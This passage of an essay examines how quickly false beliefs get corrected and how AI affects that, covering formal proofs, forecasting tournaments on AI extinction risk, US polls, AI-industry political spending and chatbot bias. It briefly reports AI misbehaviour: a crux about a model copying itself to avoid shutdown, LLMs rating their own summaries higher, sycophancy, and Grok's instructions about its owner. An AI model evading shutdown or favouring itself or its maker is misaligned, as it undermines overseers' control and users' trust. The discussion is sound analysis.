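| A theorem with a proof written for a computer | A program that checks every step | Hours or days | Hardly at all |
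| Tomorrow's weather | Tomorrow | A day | Hardly at all |
| Whether a drug works | A randomised trial | Months or years | By criticising how the trial was run |
| Whether a habit causes cancer | Comparisons of large groups | Decades | By blaming another cause |
| Long-run effects of a policy | Later events | Decades | By saying that things would have been worse without it |
| Events in the distant past | New documents or remains | Unpredictable | By reinterpreting the find |

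In 2026, mathematics became the strongest case for truth winning out. When a program checks a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, the author's reputation and eloquence make no difference. In December, OpenAI published six papers disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any space with the basic shape of a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the central theorem.

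Errors in new proofs are also corrected quickly. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-written results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that within four days, three of the proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs. Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

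However, an error may not be corrected early even when a proof would be easy to check, because somebody first has to find the proof. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It was false, but nobody could show this until an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026 (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026)).

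The effects of a tax cut are hard to check because no one can observe what would have happened without it. Supporters can credit the tax cut for any growth that follows and blame a slump on something else. Claims about the distant past are often even harder to check, though new instruments sometimes help. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists didn't accept it until the 1960s, when magnetic measurements showed that the sea floor was spreading.

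Whether people correct a mistake also depends on how much it affects their own lives. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, an essay about AI and belief, points out that people can be wrong about the age of the Earth and live normally, but those who are wrong about which side of the road to drive on soon find out. Most political beliefs are more like beliefs about the age of the Earth. Even if a policy visibly fails, one voter's mistaken support for it will have made almost no difference to that voter's own life.

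### How AI changes the delay

AI could have shortened both medical delays. An LLM can find and translate a neglected German study in seconds, and it could have pooled the two studies of sleeping babies as soon as the second came out. More generally, a truth already published no longer has to wait for a curious reader to find it in a library. But an LLM couldn't have supplied findings that researchers didn't publish until 1986 or later, and a good summary of Kennaway's statistics would have done little to persuade doctors who distrusted statistics.

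Formal checking of proofs has already sped up. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, reports that OpenAI's Lean verification of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took 17 hours. People used to need about 40 hours for a single page of a textbook. Faster checking helps most in mathematics, where feedback was already good, and does little for historians or for voters judging a tax policy.

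AI can also speed up the production of errors. If it doubled both the number of errors that people adopt each year and the share of existing errors that they correct each year, each error would last about half as long. But just as many would be in circulation at any time, so someone making a decision this year would be no better off.

Corrections could also become rarer if fewer people look for errors independently. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues) describes the worry that scientists who use the same algorithmic tools will choose similar topics and methods and leave promising areas unexplored. The newcomers in Azoulay and colleagues' study were useful because they brought ideas from elsewhere. If researchers in every field ask the same few systems what to work on, fewer of them may bring different ideas to a new field. A scientist's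 death also ends that scientist's power to discourage rivals, but an AI that learned from the scientist's papers could go on recommending the same approach until its developers retrain it.

### Beliefs held in place by trusted AI advisers

At worst, AI could stop some errors from ever being corrected. *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025) gives a scenario, labelled "speculative fiction", of how this might happen. It assumes that AI systems broadly do what they are meant to do, so the trouble comes from what users want.

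In the scenario, people in 2028 choose AI advisers that share their outlook. There is one for Trump's supporters, one for the far left and one for people in the middle. Another adviser is more accurate than any of these, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and few people use it. Users let their advisers bet against each other, and at first the accurate one wins. Then its lead shrinks, for three reasons:

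- All the advisers come to agree about precise facts that will soon be settled.
- The less accurate advisers develop worldviews in which the bets are invalid or don't matter.
- They also move towards claims that are extremely hard to test.

The advisers then compete for people who haven't yet committed to one, because these people are easier to win over than another adviser's loyal users. Eventually most people trust one adviser completely, defer to it more and more, and stop changing their beliefs.

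William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more hopeful argument in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which came out the same month but wasn't a reply to Gooen. They explicitly assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable models, so they expect competition to favour those models. They also suggest that an AI could earn trust by answering questions whose answers people can check, and that this trust might carry over to more controversial questions.

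*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* objects that people may not be able to tell which models are truthful, and may choose the ones that comfort them. Its author has since called much of the essay's language overly dramatic and now has only 30% confidence in its specific claims. But the objection fits the evidence on sycophancy, in which people thought the chatbots that agreed with them were the unbiased ones.

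Gooen's scenario and the hopeful argument agree that accurate advisers should win on facts that people can check soon. They differ over whether a good record on those facts would make people trust the same adviser about everything else. The quiz experiments by Jones and colleagues offer some hope, because participants who saw the right answers learned to resist a bad adviser on the next question. But those participants had only just met their adviser, and the questions were about physics and logic. Someone who has relied on a political adviser for years might dismiss its mistakes about checkable facts as minor and keep trusting its view of the world.

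Reality would still limit how wrong such an adviser could be, because a group with false beliefs about medicine or bridges would suffer for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this limit could weaken as people's survival and success come to depend less on what they believe. For example, if AI systems run the hospitals and design the bridges, the people who use them can be wrong about medicine and bridges without ever finding out.

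## Public belief about AI itself

People can test some beliefs about AI within minutes. Anyone who doubts that a chatbot can solve a certain kind of problem can give it one and check the answer. Other beliefs may not be clearly tested until it is too late to act on the result. The most important of these concern whether people will be able to control future systems that are much more capable than today's. Researchers can look for warning signs in current models, but later models may behave differently, and a serious loss of control might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

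If truth wins out mainly where feedback is quick, people who study AI should largely agree about what it will soon be able to do but keep disagreeing about how dangerous it will become. The best evidence comes from a tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other.

### A tournament of forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to about two years away. The other 89 were experts on AI or on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. Participants estimated the chances of various disasters, first alone and then in teams, and wrote out their reasons.

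Because nobody could check in 2022 whether humanity would survive until 2100, the organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting each other's forecasts, and gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. This gave participants good reason to argue well and understand the other side, but the scoring rewarded them for knowing what others believed, whether or not it was true.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups differed more about AI than about any other danger, and that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. Yet the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 questions about the nearer future.

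Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this stalemate would be puzzling if the participants had been methodically updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. It would be less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, and felt freer to do so when no result would soon embarrass them. In line with this, the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

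The tournament may also have been a poor setting for persuasion. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and one participant doubted that written comment threads were suited to such complicated questions. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people consider AI one of the greatest dangers. A different set of experts might have started closer to the superforecasters' views, or listened to them more.

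### How the early forecasts turned out

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
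| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The same advances in LLMs produced all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. A single surprise of this size favours the experts' view of AI progress by only about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give about 65 to 1, but that is valid only if the results are independent.

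The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were about equally accurate.

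The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But nearly everyone underestimated AI, and pooling the forecasts couldn't remove that shared error.

These results don't show who is right about extinction. Participants with the best short-range forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long run than those with the worst. A campaigner could hide this by quoting selectively, even if every quotation were true. An opponent of regulation could say that forecasters with excellent records put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and a supporter could say that the same forecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to something AI achieved within three years.

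### Why the two camps disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method, an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

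At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

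Both groups also gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, defining it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically important fields. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

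Part of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. People who interpret evidence differently can still disagree after seeing all of it, as the earlier example of Anna and Ben showed.

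The participants looked for *cruxes*, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Sceptics unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would move them, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without one. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 1.2 points of a gap of 22.7. A small effect is to be expected, because if one foreseeable result were likely to bring the two sides together, they would already disagree less.

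So some feedback on the question of control will arrive before the end of the century, but by the participants' own estimates, it will settle little by 2030. Whether their peers changed their minds was another good predictor of whether participants would change theirs, which suggests each camp relies partly on its own members' judgement.

Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed can't represent everyone who has a view on AI. Open Philanthropy, which also funds research on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. But such stubbornness is common among researchers. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from various fields who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About a third reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, a quarter reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.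 *Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast interviews about AI, likewise traces much of the argument about existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect among people who all want to avoid a catastrophe.

### What an hour did to newcomers

People new to the subject change their views much more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everybody. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave beforehand and afterwards.

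The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from about 50% to about 70%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, so this audience was not typical. The size of the change depended on how much people already knew.

| How much people had heard about AI risk | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
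|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't catching up with better-informed people. The newcomers ended up more worried than the experts, though only ten people called themselves experts and only two of those changed their answers. Their confidence also rose the most, although nothing happened in that hour to show whether Soares was right.

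The experiments on persuasion would lead us to expect roughly this result when one skilled speaker addresses an audience that knows little. A good speaker who thought the danger was imaginary might have moved the same newcomers the other way. Some people may also have given the answer they thought was expected at the event, and Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk.

### What the polls measure

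Polls regularly ask Americans what they think about AI, though most have never spent even an hour on these arguments. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five other surveys, all with randomly recruited samples. The table shows the AP-NORC result alongside results from two of those five surveys and a separate Pew survey.

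| Survey in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | Middle or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Developing too fast or too slowly | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Pew, February | Advancing too quickly or too slowly | 63% | 2% | 35% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | No middle answer |

Wording changed the size of the majority but not its direction. Few people gave a positive answer when they could choose a middle one, as in Pew's question about concern and excitement. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a poll that offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Almost the same share said "too quickly" as in the AP-NORC poll, so most of those who weren't sure would probably otherwise have said that the pace was right or too slow.

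Public opinion hasn't followed AI's abilities very closely. In figures from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% the next summer. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while the models have improved a great deal. Pew asks how people feel about AI in daily life, so their answers could reasonably stay the same as the models improve. The answers don't measure how capable or dangerous AI is.

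The same caution applies to a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 that Roser cites, in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can be very concerned about something they think improbable. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a median estimate of about one in a thousand, yet many of them considered their own estimates worryingly high and could have given the same answer as the 73%.

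Even when a survey asks for a number, the answer can depend on how the question is put. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave different examples, the median was 1 in 15 million. Most people probably had no estimate before they were asked, and based their answer on cues in the question.

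A poll is evidence of how dangerous AI is only if the people answering have some independent information about it. Most of them have heard about AI from the same news stories, films and company announcements, so the majority view is weak evidence, though it could still be right. Polls are better evidence of what people want from their government. About eight in ten respondents to an AP-NORC poll said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, and an official can act on that without knowing whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%.

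### Who supplies the claims

Almost everyone who tells the public about AI has something to gain from being believed. AI companies have reasons to call their products safe, but they can also benefit from warning about them, because a warning implies that the product is powerful and because strict rules may burden smaller rivals more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. They may well mean it. Since a company could profit from either message, readers can't tell from its financial interest which one is false.

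The companies and their investors also fund political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation, mostly through super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, is backed by people connected with OpenAI and by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aim as blocking state rules on AI and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. An offshoot called Build American AI runs advertisements for federal regulation in place of state laws, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). On the other side, Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its network received $20 million from Anthropic.

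Sledge (2026) tracked this money for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the figures. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against the candidate Alex Bores, who had written a New York bill to regulate AI. Bores lost, but thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke disclosure rules. Whether or not it did, voters find it harder to judge a message when they can't see who paid for it.

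The money didn't reliably buy victories. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their spending on competitive races went to losing candidates. The AI super PACs' biggest bet in the general election, in South Carolina, also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters choose candidates for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence of whether the advertisements changed anyone's beliefs about AI.

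Advocacy groups have interests of their own. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a national poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Such a group can choose which questions to ask and which results to publicize. Its findings may still be sound, and the easiest check is whether pollsters with no stake in the answer get similar results. Groups like MIRI also depend on donors who take the danger from AI seriously, so they would lose support if people stopped worrying.

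Politicians mix claims about AI with other aims. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, Reuters reported that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Competition with China could be a reason to move fast even if the danger is real, so it isn't evidence that the danger is a hoax. Labow reports that 39% of voters trust neither party to handle AI well.

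Interested parties can also use AI to imitate the public. In 2019, a Harvard student named Max Weiss had an LLM write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme and submitted them to the federal government's website. They made up more than half of all comments, and people in a test Weiss ran couldn't tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. Today's models are far stronger than the one he used, and the method would work just as well in a consultation about AI.

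### Asking a chatbot about AI

A person who distrusts all these sources might ask a chatbot whether AI is dangerous or whether the company that made it behaves responsibly, but the chatbot has no special insight into either question. It can't inspect its own training to learn what its developers did, and the developers use that training to decide how it should present itself. Most of the text it learned from describes earlier models, so unless it searches the web, it may describe AI as less capable than it now is.

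Grok's instructions about Elon Musk showed that a company can interfere with what its chatbot says about the company's head. Anthropic, by contrast, says in its published constitution for Claude that the company's interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. Users can't confirm that Claude meets this standard just by asking it, since a candid model and a subtly biased one could both give answers that sound fair.

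A model can also favour itself without being told to. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that LLMs asked to grade summaries tended to score their own higher than those written by people or other models, even when human judges thought the quality was equal. Preferring its own summaries is different from defending its maker, but the finding is a reason to test a model for both.

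Outsiders could run such a test fairly cheaply by giving several models the same account of a safety failure, changing only the name of the company, and checking whether each model's answers are more lenient toward its own maker. This wouldn't detect a bias that all the models share, such as a tendency to reassure people about AI in general. To detect that, testers would need to compare the answers with something outside the models, such as records of past incidents. There is no correct answer to compare with for the chance of a future catastrophe, so testers could check only whether a model's answer includes the range of informed opinion and the reasons for it.

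### Tools for judging claims about AI

Some researchers want to build AI systems to help people reason about questions like these. In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought argue for developing useful AI applications faster, including tools for forecasting and for helping groups work out what is true. Such a tool could track which commentators' predictions had come true, or point out that a campaign had quoted only one of the superforecasters' two numbers.

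The main difficulty is that people have to know which tools to trust. A political committee could release its own fact-checking assistant, and it might look as good as an honest one and be more pleasant to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse hoped that AI could earn trust on questions people can check and carry it over to controversial ones. The tournament gives reason to doubt that plan, because among its human participants, accuracy on checkable questions gave almost no information about who was right to worry. The test was small, with 38 questions and a few years of results, and the next large group of questions will not resolve until 2030.

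AI tools' long-range forecasts could be tested sooner than those of human forecasters. Developers could train a model only on text written before 2010, say, ask it to predict the following 15 years, and check its answers immediately. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget what they know. The developers would have to keep later information out of the training text, and users would need to trust whoever ran the test. Even a model that did well on every earlier decade could be wrong about one in which machines came to outperform people at nearly everything, because the past contains no example of that.
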